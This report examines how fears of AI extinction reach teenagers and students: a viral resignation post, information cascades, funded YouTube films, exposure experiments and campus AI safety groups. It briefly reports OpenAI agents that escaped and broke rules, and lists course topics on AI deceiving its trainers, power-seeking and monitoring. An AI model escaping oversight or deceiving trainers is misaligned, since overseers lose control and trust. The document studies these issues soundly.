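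"Something Big Is Happening", a February 2026 post about the progress of AI, got well over 100 million views, according to a hostile newsletter article, *AI could kill all humans!* (Stewartson, 2026). Stewartson calls the post "spooky" and says an AI investor wrote it with a chatbot.

Coxon's colleagues made his post harder to dismiss. Hubinger put the risk above 10%, confirmed that he and others at Anthropic believe AI could kill everyone, and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". Within about 48 hours, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

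The story then spread beyond the technology press. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously. Anderson Cooper interviewed him, and TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) summarised his message as nobody has to worry about AI wiping out the world "... yet". Gizmodo ran the headline *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, though Coxon told Axios that "the word doom is kind of silly". An arts reporter in a group chat of journalists asked Forlini, who reports on AI, what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse".

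Commentators have offered two explanations for why this post spread when similar ones had not. Six months earlier, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), a podcast episode with Nate Soares, had assumed that the public had lost interest. Lichtenberg attributes the change to anger over data centres, which most Americans opposed in polls in February and March 2026. Forlini points to OpenAI's escaped agents, which had given people a concrete example of AI breaking rules. Both explanations are plausible. People who are already annoyed with AI companies over electricity bills may be more willing to listen to a former employee who criticises those companies, even though the bills are no reason to believe in extinction.

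### Did young people see it?

Some teenagers and students must have seen the post, given the numbers, but none of these counts is broken down by age. The reactions that reporters collected came mostly from adults, such as politicians, other journalists, therapists and the mother in Washington who cleared her schedule. There are also no polls of teenagers or students with the same question about extinction from shortly before and shortly after September 8, so we can't tell how much the post changed what they believed or felt.

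In Moneywise's *What’s ‘doom trolling’*, Rida Rahim, a second-year computer science student at New York Institute of Technology, describes being told to learn AI tools to stay competitive while constantly seeing headlines about lost jobs and existential risks. Rahim says this tension can create "confusion, anxiety, and skepticism". This is one student's view of young people in general, and it mixes dread about AI with anxiety about losing jobs.

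Viral posts about AI reach younger teenagers. In Prolific North's *My daughter deleted AI*, a parent describes how their 13-year-old daughter and all her friends removed AI from their phones after a TikTok trend. Nothing in the article suggests that the girls feared extinction, but a frightening claim could probably spread through a group of friends in the same way.

Coxon's post gave a young reader very little to do. He mainly asked researchers at AI companies to consider whether to keep working under present conditions. Forlini complains that Coxon named no project to stop and no law to pass, which makes him more likely to cause anxiety than change. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". Forlini still thinks the post was worthwhile, because it may encourage other insiders to speak. But if Blashki is right that worries ease once they become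 specific and people can act on them, a vague warning addressed to someone else is a bad one for an anxious 16-year-old to read.

### How a warning snowballs

A process that the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade may have helped Coxon's post spread. It depends on the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how likely something is partly by how easily it comes to mind.

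Suppose an alarming claim happens to get noticed. People who see it can call the danger to mind more easily, so it seems more likely to them. Some repeat it because they are convinced, and others because they would look foolish or callous if they disagreed. Journalists then cover it because so many people are talking about it, and a new audience finds it even more plausible because it seems to be everywhere. Eventually a student may have heard the claim from ten sources without realising that all ten got it from the same post.

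Old warnings can come back in the same way. After Coxon resigned, the entertainment site Bored Panda published *Stephen Hawking’s 2014 Warning About AI Resurfaces*. Hawking had died in 2018, so the warning contained no new information about AI, but it gave readers another famous name to associate with the danger.

Even careful people can end up following a crowd. Lichtenberg describes a related idea, the information cascade, in which it becomes rational to ignore one's own judgement. Suppose students take turns saying aloud whether some danger is real. At the start it is as likely to be real as not, and each student has a private hunch that is right two times out of three. The first two say the danger is real. The third student's hunch is that it isn't, but she can infer two hunches against her own, so she sensibly agrees with them. The fourth student knows that the third would have agreed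 whatever her hunch was, so he learns nothing from her answer and is in the same position she was in. A hundred students can end up agreeing when only the first two have contributed any information.

If the danger is real, the chance that the first two people both suspect it is 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9. If it isn't real, the chance that both wrongly suspect it is 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9. A crowd that forms this way is therefore right four times out of five. A newcomer who sees only a hundred people agreeing can't tell whether they are right, and will probably be much more than 80% sure that they are.

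A cascade can amplify true and false warnings alike, because people repeat a claim when it is prominent and others believe it, whether or not it is true. As Lichtenberg points out, the reach of Coxon's post is no evidence that he is more credible than Sharma or Hinton. It's no evidence against him either. A critic who says "this is just a cascade" has explained why people are talking about extinction but hasn't shown that they are wrong.

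Coxon's most quoted claim was about what the people building AI believe. Three of his colleagues, Hubinger, Marks and Benton, are good witnesses on that subject, so they added evidence that view counts can't. They are weaker evidence that the belief is correct, because people who work at the same company read much of the same research and may share the same mistakes. Similarly, the content writer who felt that she had consulted thirty doctors had far fewer than thirty independent opinions if many of them had formed theirs by reading each other.

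The September episode also may not have been a cascade. Showing that it was would require evidence that people changed their minds because others had, and view counts only measure how often the post appeared. In September, unlike in February, the public knew about OpenAI's escaped agents, so some people may have taken Coxon more seriously than Sharma for a good reason.

### Podcasts and films

A post takes seconds to read, while a podcast interview can last for hours. An interview with Yudkowsky introduced the content writer to the most pessimistic researchers. Podcast listeners hear not only what a guest thinks but also how calm or frightened the guest sounds and how the host reacts.

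Television works in a similar way. On September 9, Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that an estimate above 10% was "not unreasonable", and the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball's Prospect essay, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, recounts the exchange. Anyone watching alone saw an experienced journalist lost for words, whereas the students in Chicago had heard Hinton say worse in a room where people laughed.

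Few reliable audience figures exist for podcasts on AI risk. One analysis credited the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on dangers from AI, with 17 million YouTube views. A video creator pointed out that this was the total for the institute's whole channel and that the podcast had about 1 million. According to the creator, most of the channel's views came from a few films about killer robots and nuclear war. YouTube figures also leave out people who listen on audio apps, where the host of another podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, says he gets more engagement.

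In 2025, AI in Context, a YouTube channel run by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, released a film about the AI 2027 scenario. The team expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views. By December the film had 8.9 million views, 1.4 million hours of watch time and 35,000 comments, according to *Retrospective and learnings from AI in Context* (2025). The channel's second film, about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", had 2.7 million views.

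The team says the first film succeeded partly because it told a story, with a cinematic look, a charming presenter and "emotional weight at the end". But its 8.9 million views total 1.4 million hours, an average of a little over nine minutes per view, or 29% of the film. Unless they skipped ahead, most viewers probably never reached the ending. Some must have watched the whole film, but the team can't tell from averages alone how those people felt afterwards.

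A story can frighten people without giving them reasons. One critic, Matt Reardon, objected that the film doesn't make an argument. A commenter on the retrospective added that the film left out important caveats, especially that the forecast depends heavily on its authors' guesses. Someone who accepted the scenario because the film was gripping would struggle to say what evidence should change their mind, and would not yet have a considered belief about the risk. But the film does cite serious researchers, and a curious viewer could look up their work.

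Of the ratings it received, 97.3% were positive. A common complaint about both films was that they were fear-mongering. One admirer of the channel wrote that the presenter's gentle voice "broke my heart", which may be a sign of distress as well as praise. The team admits that it has no good data on who watches the films or whether the films change what people do. It wants viewers to act on what they've learned but isn't sure what to suggest.

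### Who pays for them?

Much of the money for explanatory videos comes from people who think the danger is real. For *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), Chen and Abramovitch collected costs and viewing figures for a number of channels, partly by asking the people who ran them. They had a stake in whether the videos were cost-effective, because Chen works at Manifund, a funding platform that had backed several video projects, and Abramovitch helps decide which projects receive money through it.

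| Channel or film | Estimated cost | Known sources of money |
|---|---|---|
| Rational Animations | $4.4 million | Grants, including about $2.8 million from Open Philanthropy and $400,000 from the FTX Future Fund |
| Robert Miles | About $1 million over ten years | About $300,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund |
| The Cognitive Revolution | $750,000 over two years | About $500,000 earned, mainly from sponsors |
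| AI in Context's film on AI 2027 | $126,000, or about $160,000 by the team's later estimate | 80,000 Hours |

The costs include the estimated value of people's time. Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund are grant-makers with roots in effective altruism. The FTX Future Fund was the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022.

To compare the channels, Chen and Abramovitch estimated how many "quality-adjusted viewer-minutes" each one produced per dollar. They multiplied a video's views by its length and by the share of it that people watched, which they put at 33% when they had no better figure. They then multiplied this by three ratings: how valuable the audience is, how well the video conveys its message, and how closely that message matches what the donor wants people to hear. With the default 33%, a ten-minute video that cost $5,000 and got 100,000 views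 scores 66 viewer-minutes per dollar if all three ratings are 1. Rating the audience 4 instead raises the score to 264 for the same watch time.

By this measure, good channels produce 150 to 300 adjusted minutes of viewing per dollar. A dollar would buy about 10 ordinary minutes if it were spent paying people the average global wage to watch, and about 8 if it were spent on YouTube advertising.

The ranking is uncertain. The creator who corrected the podcast figures also said that Chen and Abramovitch had greatly underestimated the viewing time of his own short videos and overstated their cost threefold, and that his score should be 389 rather than 18. He added that people watch only about 12% of his most popular podcasts, and that some podcasters buy views through advertising. A response on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, argues that minutes are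 the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act.

The ratings show what kind of viewer the donors might value. An audience counts for more if its members are influential, very intelligent or "at a pivotal time in their career", which describes many university students. Chen and Abramovitch acknowledge that the audience rating could in theory be negative, for someone who would be better off not watching, but suggest ignoring that possibility. A video would therefore lose no points for distressing a student, and repeat viewing might raise its score.

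Funders have since wanted more of these videos. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* offers twenty people three months of paid work making YouTube films, podcasts, TikToks and Instagram reels. It advertises the field as "attention arbitrage" in which each dollar buys two hours of viewing.

Other money goes to creators who already have an audience. On September 5, three days before Coxon resigned, the German physicist Sabine Hossenfelder told her YouTube viewers that a lobbying organisation had offered to pay her to say that AI would destroy humanity. According to *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), an article from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, the organisation wouldn't say who was funding it, and the script specified which papers to cite and how frightened to look. She refused. Hers is the only account of the offer, so it can't show how often creators accept such deals.

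The other side also pays creators. The same article says that Build American AI, a group opposed to regulation, pays $5,000 for an optimistic video. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, from November 2026, identifies more than 80 influencers on X who were probably paid to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry, including attacks on "AI doomers". Few disclosed any payment. A teenager who sees both kinds of post has little chance of knowing which ones were paid for.

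Advertising for AI regulation doesn't always focus on extinction. According to 虎嗅网, the Future of Life Institute spent $8 million on advertising in key American states, using a mother's account of her child's suicide. The ads may be upsetting to watch, but they concern a harm that has already happened to a family.

### What experiments on exposure have found

Extinction doesn't seem to move people to act, which is one reason to choose a nearer harm. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for organisations that try to influence opinion or policy, tested messages about AI on the public. They found that concern rose more readily when messages dealt with jobs, relationships or mental health, and they argue that campaigns built on extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't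 connect the danger to their own lives. Their work came ten months before Coxon's post, which at least got people's attention. Their findings are also averages across the public, and the content writer, for one, had no trouble connecting the danger to her own life.

The best experiments on exposure, reported in Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), tested the common criticism that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing. The Spectator Australia's *No sacred cows* makes this criticism of a documentary featuring Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive, and argues that policymakers should worry about civil rights instead of science fiction. The three online survey experiments included 10,800 people in total. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present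 harms or its benefits.

The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants still worried more about the present harms. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'" The forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* notes that Hoes herself had called the extinction scenario "sci-fi doom", so she is unlikely to have been hoping to vindicate the people who warn about it. The result makes it unconvincing to claim that such warnings distract the public from present harms, but they could still distract politicians, who have limited time to pass laws.

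For AI dread, the more important finding is that reading a few headlines raised concern about catastrophe at all. Estimates of the risk also rose at the Harvard talk. But neither study measured distress. Hoes and Gilardi asked adults how concerned they were, and Kestin and Soares asked for probabilities. Neither they nor Trippenbach and colleagues set out to study teenagers. A few headlines in a survey are also much less exposure than six months of warnings in a social media feed. The effect on a young person who watches such warnings every night could be much larger, or it could wear off as they become familiar.

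### Is it a sales pitch?

Coxon insisted in his post that "this is not a marketing stunt", an accusation critics have made about such warnings for years. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising. If AI can end civilisation, he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering selling shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars, and investors will pay that much only for an extremely powerful technology.

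This is a reasonable account of why talk of extinction might not put investors off, but it works less well for ordinary customers. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found that they promise efficiency and help for people starting businesses. AI companies apparently prefer not to mention the risk of extinction when they advertise to the public.

Others suspect that the companies want a particular kind of regulation. Moneywise quotes a technology investigator, Matt Aubin, who says that if AI threatens all of civilisation, people will trust only a few large companies to build it, and smaller competitors will lose out. The computer scientist Cal Newport coined "doom trolling" to describe how companies solemnly describe the harm their models will do while acting as if they can't stop it. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*,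 Newport argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines, but that the companies' obsession with them is still dangerous.

Ball thinks the industry has imposed the whole story. In his view, technology companies have spent years cultivating a myth of geniuses who make things the rest of us can't understand, so journalists assume the people who build AI must know best about its dangers. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who laments "how expertise is being constructed" in the news. The criticism of journalists is fair, because being good at training models doesn't make someone good at forecasting the next decade. But the companies didn't invent the story, though they may have amplified it. Ball's own history of the idea includes Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, and Hawking, a physicist, neither of whom was selling AI.

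Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, from 2023, makes an older version of the charge against campaigners. It says that Altman at least has products to sell, whereas for people like Yudkowsky the panic is the product and the source of their income. Some people do earn a living by warning about AI, as the grants to YouTube channels show. But people also earn a living by warning about smoking, so the income is a reason to check what they say, not to reject it.

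Many people who warn about AI gain nothing from its sale, or lose something by speaking. Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he no longer benefits if the company's value rises. He still owns shares in OpenAI, which slightly weakens this example, and he gained sudden fame. Hinton gave up his job at Google to speak freely. The warnings would also be a risky way to help AI companies, since Senator Bernie Sanders has been working on a bill to pause AI development.

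Most teenagers have to take someone's word about the dangers of AI, so the motives of the people warning them matter. But those motives don't show whether AI is dangerous. A student who calms down because a friend tells her the warnings are all marketing still hasn't heard a reason to think the danger is small, and the next researcher who resigns with nothing to gain may well frighten her again.

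## What do campus AI safety groups tell students, and how do they recruit?

Campus AI safety groups tell students that advanced AI could kill vast numbers of people or permanently take control of the world from humans. They spend most of their teaching time on technical and policy work that might prevent this. They recruit with emails, free meals and personal invitations. Much of their money comes from one foundation. Some students came to believe in the danger through these groups or similar programmes, and others were worried before they joined. Nobody seems to have published a survey asking members whether joining made them more distressed.

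### From a free dinner to a job

At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), most people join the AI safety group through an eight-week reading course, according to MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved*. In term time, about ten students meet each week in the group's office with two experienced members, and the group provides dinner. Students have no work to do between meetings and need no background in AI. MIT's group calls the course a "fellowship", as do the groups at Harvard and Toronto.

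Those who finish can apply for membership. Members can use the office at any hour, get free computing power and meet visiting researchers, recently including Nate Soares. The MIT and Harvard groups hold a joint weekend retreat each semester, and the MIT group helps run a machine learning bootcamp outside term. Former members work in government and at OpenAI and Anthropic, so a student who joins because she fears what AI companies are building could later work for one.

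Harvard's group, the AI Safety Student Team (AISST), is harder to get into. It has received over a hundred applications a semester for its technical course and accepted about half, according to its *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*. Graduates then face "a high bar" for membership, according to its *AISST Membership Application*.

Gabriel Mukobi, then a Stanford student, explained the reasoning behind this structure most clearly in his 2022 plan, *The Tree of Life*. He proposed attracting a wide range of students to Stanford AI Alignment with mass emails, short talks at the start of classes, and free food and books. A reading group would then act as a "funnel" to show who was interested and suited to the work. Organisers would do everything they could to get the students who remained jobs in AI safety, mostly through one-to-one meetings and weekly work sessions. He estimated that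 one organiser working ten hours a week could support 16 students in reading groups and five core members. His main measure of success was how many students changed careers because of the group.

Mukobi wrote a year later that the group had diverged significantly from some of these plans. Organisers elsewhere still think in similar terms. *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* reports that the group placed at least 15 members in AI safety roles in a year. It advises other groups to spot talented students during the introductory course and spend a lot of time on them.

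Members also do research and public work as students. MIT AI Alignment counts 43 papers by its members and alumni. Members at Georgia Tech have demonstrated on Capitol Hill the security weaknesses of language models and have run a war game for research staff.

### How much of the teaching is about catastrophe?

The AI Safety Student Team at Harvard writes in *Our Mission* that many experts expect AI to match people in every domain within one or two decades, and that an AI with the wrong goals "could seek to defeat humanity". It also quotes the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Students who read only that page might expect the group's eight-week program to be all about catastrophe.

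The courses are drier. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) lists these topics for the summer, after an optional-sounding, self-paced introduction to machine learning:

| Week | Topic | What students discuss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trends and timelines | How fast AI is improving and when AGI might arrive |
| 2 | Outer alignment | How designers can set a goal that differs from what they want |
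| 3 | Inner alignment | How a system can learn the wrong goal or deceive its trainers |
| 4 | Threat models | Power-seeking AI, biological and cyber attacks, gradual loss of human control |
| 5 | Control and oversight | Ways to monitor and restrain systems that people can't fully trust |
| 6 | Interpretability and evaluations | Ways to look inside a system and test it |
| 7 | Governance and liability | Tort law, export controls and the regulation of computing power |
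| 8 | Research and careers | How to do safety research and find work in it |

Only the week on threat models is mainly about catastrophe. The other weeks also touch on it, since the material on alignment explains how a catastrophe could start and the material on control, testing and governance is about preventing one. Still, students spend far more time on how systems work and what people might do about them than on how everyone could die.

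All twelve core and recommended works in MIT AI Alignment's *Week 4*, which covers threat models, explain or argue for the danger from AI, and none is by a sceptic such as LeCun. The core readings include AI in Context's film about the AI 2027 scenario and an explanation of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system can be highly capable and have almost any goal, so intelligence doesn't guarantee good values. Students do study arguments for both faster and slower progress in MIT AI Alignment's *Week 1*, and discussion leaders may raise objections. But a student could finish the course able to explain why AI might kill everyone without having read a good case that it won't, which would leave her with little idea of what should change her mind.

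The order of the topics may matter to a frightened student. She watches the film halfway through the course, then spends most of the remaining weeks studying possible remedies with the group over dinner. A student who drops out after the film learns about the danger but not the remedies, much as the content writer did when she read about AI alone.

Harvard's policy course covers a wider range of harms. *AISST Policy Fellowship Syllabus* (2025), from the AI Safety Student Team at Harvard, assigns parts of an international scientific report in the second week: seven pages on malicious use, three on loss of control, and six on jobs, inequality between countries and market concentration. Students also read an essay that week on why alignment could be hard, and they move on to regulation by the third week.

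Groups borrow heavily from each other. The Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students adapted its policy course from Harvard's, and according to TAISI (2025), Toronto's alignment course is almost a copy of one by the training organisation BlueDot. Copying saves volunteers a lot of work. It also means members at different universities may share views because they did the same readings.

Students can now also learn about AI safety in ordinary university courses. One at Stanford (2025) included a lecture on the need for AI safety "Beyond the Hype". In another Stanford course, *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence*, students consider why some people call the risks a global priority and others call them overhyped, according to the course description. Considering both positions is a better way to start forming a view of the risks than a reading list from one side.

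### Where the money comes from

In 2018 Paul Edwards, a Stanford fellow who had spent decades studying nuclear war and climate change, began helping the epidemiologist Steve Luby develop a class for first-year students on preventing human extinction. Edwards expected the students to worry about AI surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, but he found that some were more concerned about AI becoming as smart as people and destroying mankind.

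According to a 2023 Washington Post report republished by Anchorage Daily News, Open Philanthropy later gave the two men more than $1.5 million to launch the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which supports student research, holds an annual conference and sponsors a student group. Stanford EA's *Meet the Team* credits Kuhan Jeyapragasan and other members of the university's effective altruism group with founding the initiative, which is compatible with the Post's account. Jeyapragasan also set up AI safety programmes at MIT and Harvard.

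By 2023 Open Philanthropy was offering undergraduates who led AI safety groups up to $80,000 a year, plus $14,500 for health insurance and up to $100,000 for group expenses. The Washington Post found that groups had appeared on about 20 American and European campuses in a year and a half, many led by students with this funding. The foundation had spent nearly half a billion dollars in total to prepare people to work against rogue AI, through think tanks, prizes and YouTube channels as well as universities.

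Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, still provides much of the money, but students usually deal with an intermediary. In 2025 the foundation closed its own programme for university groups and passed most of the AI safety groups to Kairos, a non-profit that trains people for the field. Covarrubias and Topaz (2025) announced the replacement scheme in *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*. According to Kairos' *Pathfinder Fellowship*, organisers can get mentors and money for computing, speakers and pizza. Only graduate students can apply for a stipend, so undergraduates apparently can no longer earn $80,000 for running a group.

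Kairos (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving has committed $50 million to it over two years for campus groups, workshops, research training and new organisations. Kairos says the number of campus organisers it supports each semester has grown from 15 to over 100. In the autumn of 2025, it reports, it supported 65 organisers at 51 universities in 11 countries.

There is no complete count of groups, since some don't use this scheme. In *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, Chin and Rodskog (2026) introduced the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, a project to start more groups in the United States with funding from Kairos. They found groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities, so most students at leading American universities may have no group to join, though many could take an online course.

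Membership figures are even patchier. In March 2023, Harvard's group had 35 members from Harvard and MIT, plus about 50 students in its course, according to The Harvard Crimson. The group more recently reported about 95 members on an undated application page. MIT's group now claims more than 300 active members and over 1,300 people on Slack, the messaging service. The MIT figures include people from other universities, and the Slack count may include people who joined for a free dinner in 2024 and never returned.

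### How students describe joining

The most detailed account of students joining is *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time*, published in April 2026 in the University of Pennsylvania's student publication 34th Street Magazine. Hazem Hassan, a first-year engineering student, had discovered effective altruism at school in Egypt and looked forward to joining Penn's group. When he entered its Slack, "there was nobody". The previous organisers had graduated or taken leave to work on AI safety.

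Hassan revived the club. At its first general meeting, over cheap pizza, he said that training a guide dog for a blind American cost about $40,000 in 2013, and that the same money could prevent 2,000 people in Africa from going blind. A student could agree with this and not know that much of the effective altruism movement now worries about AI. At Stanford, by contrast, Mukobi described the danger from AI in his recruiting email, which also offered free boba tea. He presented two possible futures, one without disease or poverty and one in which AI brought "human extinction or our permanent disempowerment". He didn't mention effective altruism, which he thought put off some suitable students.

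While rebuilding the Penn club, Hassan read deeply in the movement's online forums and gradually developed a sense of dread, 34th Street Magazine says. He was especially moved by a study in which, according to the magazine, even sceptical superforecasters gave a 7.6% chance that by 2100 AI would either kill more than half of humanity or make the world about as unhappy as Yemen is now. Hassan compared this to guessing a number from one to 13, with half of everybody dying if the guess was correct. His comparison overstates the risk of mass death, because the 7.6% also covers a miserable world in which nobody has died. The much lower superforecaster figure that the content writer found was for extinction alone.

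Hassan had planned to become an entrepreneur and give money away. He began to consider AI safety instead because he thought it would obviously be worth changing the odds from one in 13 to one in 13.1. If the danger is the death of half of humanity, that reduction of about 0.06 percentage points would save about 2.4 million lives on average. One student is very unlikely to change the odds by that much, but this reasoning can make any other career, or an evening off, seem hard to justify.

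Other students heard the argument even younger. Evan Osgood was still at school when the Atlas Fellowship flew him to Berkeley for 12 days of lectures and games. Coefficient Giving and the FTX Future Fund paid for the programme, which chose 100 people aged 13 to 19 from over 4,000 applicants in 2022 and offered scholarships of up to $50,000. Osgood heard alignment researchers describe their work and left convinced that the problem was serious. Samuel Ratnam, who also attended Atlas, said that another school programme, Non-Trivial, had made him "AI safety-pilled". He felt that its worksheets "indoctrinate you into an ideology". He later returned to help run Non-Trivial and tried to persuade others. He now does alignment research and lives with other people in the field.

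In August 2026 Hassan began restarting Penn's separate AI safety group. In *Help (re)start AI Safety at UPenn!*, Hazem and galchen2 (2026) thank the AI Safety Seeding Initiative and people they met at effective altruism conferences for urging them to do it. They were joining the Kairos scheme, which came with funding, and looking for anyone who could help.

### Wealthy donors and young recruits

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of rich effective altruists. He drew on work by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture, who traced more than $1 billion of spending on existential risk to a small circle of donors. She concluded that the movement was "top down" rather than grassroots. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, put the charge to Matthew Adelstein, a 21-year-old student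 who writes about effective altruism. He called the reality "more fragmented and less sinister", and pointed out that wealthy people believing a risk is serious is not an argument against the risk.

Adelstein is right about the risk, and Sacks exaggerates the donors' influence on public opinion, since most people who dislike AI have other reasons. But Weiss-Blatt has a point about campuses. The Seeding Initiative exists to find students who haven't thought of founding a group and convince them to start one, and it asks people who refer candidates to "have a low bar". The worry about AI at Stanford in 2018 seems to have come from students, while in 2026 a paid network encouraged a willing student at Penn.

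The students' ages make the money more troubling. A 40-year-old can accept a free trip and still dismiss the lecture, but that may be harder for a 16-year-old who has just won a large scholarship and been told by impressive adults that she could help save the world. Donors who believe in the danger would answer that sports academies and the army also recruit teenagers, and that it would be odd to keep quiet about a threat to those teenagers' lives. That justifies telling teenagers about the danger, but not attaching $50,000 to the message, at least without making sure they also hear from someone who disagrees.

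Timnit Gebru, who formerly co-led Google's work on ethical AI, objects that talk of rogue AI has "hijacked" the conversation and drawn attention from harms such as racist mortgage algorithms. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy replied that such harms deserve a robust response, and that the foundation chose the speculative risks partly because others were neglecting them. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that hearing about AI catastrophe doesn't make the public care less about present harms. But students have limited time, and talented programmers who work on rogue AI during their degrees have less time to work on present harms. Stanford students now have an alternative in Stanford Critical AI, which launched in March 2026 to study how AI affects power, ethics and governance.

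### Pressure to agree

Crystal Lin, a former co-president of the effective altruism club at the University of Toronto, found the ideas interesting but quit. The movement's central organisation gave her club grant money and mentors, whom she found "proselytize-y". The club was officially only introducing students to ideas, but she told 34th Street Magazine that it was hard to do that without implying that they ought to choose their careers accordingly. "I didn't enjoy how instrumental I felt," she said.

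Hassan openly accepts that the club is partly for recruiting, since persuading several people to work on AI safety multiplies his own impact. He also hopes the club will be fun. Organisers who count career changes, as Mukobi planned to, have an obvious reason to prefer members who come to believe the danger is large.

None of this proves that groups push students towards a high P(doom). The Washington Post reported that members may spend hours adjusting their own estimates, but it didn't report anyone getting into trouble for a low one. A group could end up full of worried people without any pressure. Someone who finishes the course thinking the risk is one in a million has little reason to spend an hour applying for membership, so she leaves, and the group's average estimate rises. A newcomer would still meet a group in which almost everyone takes the danger seriously, and might conclude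 that sensible people take it seriously too.

Defenders of the groups say the groups encourage argument. AI Safety USC says the course at the University of Southern California aims to let participants "develop their own views" rather than defer to others. The Global Challenges Project, which runs free three-day workshops for students, told visitors to its website in 2023 that they were right to be sceptical. These are good aims, but they don't show how sceptics are treated in the discussions. Edwards liked the writing on the movement's forums, where authors revise their work in response to comments, but thought it created "a kind of alternate universe" without academic experts to check it.

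Open debate can also be unpleasant for students. A student whom 34th Street Magazine calls Alice described the last night of the Atlas Fellowship, when an instructor took her away from a party to argue that biological differences might explain men's greater success in logical pursuits. He set a timer and told her she could leave when it went off. When it did, she was crying, and she stayed to argue. Two other men at the camp had also challenged her beliefs. Hassan defends the movement's willingness to discuss almost any idea, as long as people argue in good faith. Alice didn't believe these men were looking for the truth, and afterwards she limited her contact with effective altruists.

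Lin and Alice were both free to leave, which supports the defence that membership is voluntary. But leaving is harder for someone like Ratnam, whose research and housemates are all in the same field. If he came to doubt the danger, he might have to reconsider both his work and where he lives.

### Does joining help with the fear?

Hassan told 34th Street Magazine that "a lot of people [in EA] actually have mental health issues." He compared believing in the danger from AI to thinking that the whole world has cancer when nobody else believes it. He said AI risk had made him less happy and less excited about the far future, but that this doesn't make the ideas wrong. His remark about other members is an impression, and the movement may attract students who would have been unhappy anyway.

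Hassan's comparison also suggests that if part of a student's misery is that nobody nearby believes them, a weekly dinner with ten people who do should relieve some of it. Groups also give members something to do, which helped the PauseAI volunteer and is what Blashki recommends to anxious patients. But the students whom the groups want can get this relief most easily. Harvard's group turns down about half of the applicants to its course, and a frightened student with no talent for mathematics could feel as useless after a rejection as the content writer did.

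Running a group can itself be stressful. Chin and Rodskog warn that founding one is scary and takes a lot of time, and that the founder becomes "the AI safety person" on campus. An organizer who thinks the outcome matters to billions of people may find it hard to cancel a meeting because of exams. Burnout seems likely in these circumstances, but there are no figures on how common it is.

Organisers' published advice has mostly been about problems other than students' distress. Mukobi worried that his group might train people who go on to make AI more powerful, or might damage the field's reputation, and he wanted to keep students from dropping out because they were busy or felt they didn't belong. His list of risks doesn't include frightening students. The main lessons from Georgia Tech's organisers concern finding talent, meeting members one to one and being punctual. Organisers could use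 one-to-one meetings to ask whether a student is losing sleep. PauseAI's safeguarding rules deal with distress more clearly than these recruiting plans do.

### Do groups create the fear or attract it?

Some students worry about AI before any campus group reaches them. Joseph Kostousov, who founded Toronto's AI safety society with start-up money from Kairos, learned about the problem in his last year of school and thought "this is pretty bad", according to the University of Toronto's *Studying AI safety through student collaboration*. Edwards's students were already concerned about rogue AI when his class began. Events outside universities bring in others. Applications to SPAR, a part-time research programme that Kairos runs, rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months of 2026. Many applicants said that recent events, such as the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, had sparked their interest.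 SPAR began at Berkeley with 38 participants, according to Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students (2023).

Other students changed their minds about AI after getting involved. Mukobi, who campaigned for farm animals, found it hard to believe that AI could wipe out humanity. He then joined Stanford's effective altruism club, and by 2022 the warnings seemed prescient to him, partly because AI had improved so much. Osgood credits a presentation with the change, and Ratnam credits a set of worksheets. All three came away with a new belief and a career plan, but neither the magazine nor the Washington Post describes any of them as distressed.

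Many members may simply find the subject interesting, and a student who enjoys the mathematics can attend for years without dread. In *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction*, by Jay, Natalia and Atticus, Jay, who helps run the Harvard group, says he chose a university class on AI safety because he liked the professor's views and wanted to understand the threats more fully. A commenter on the Harvard AI Safety Team's post announcing the group was pleased that presenting alignment as an interesting problem might have worked.

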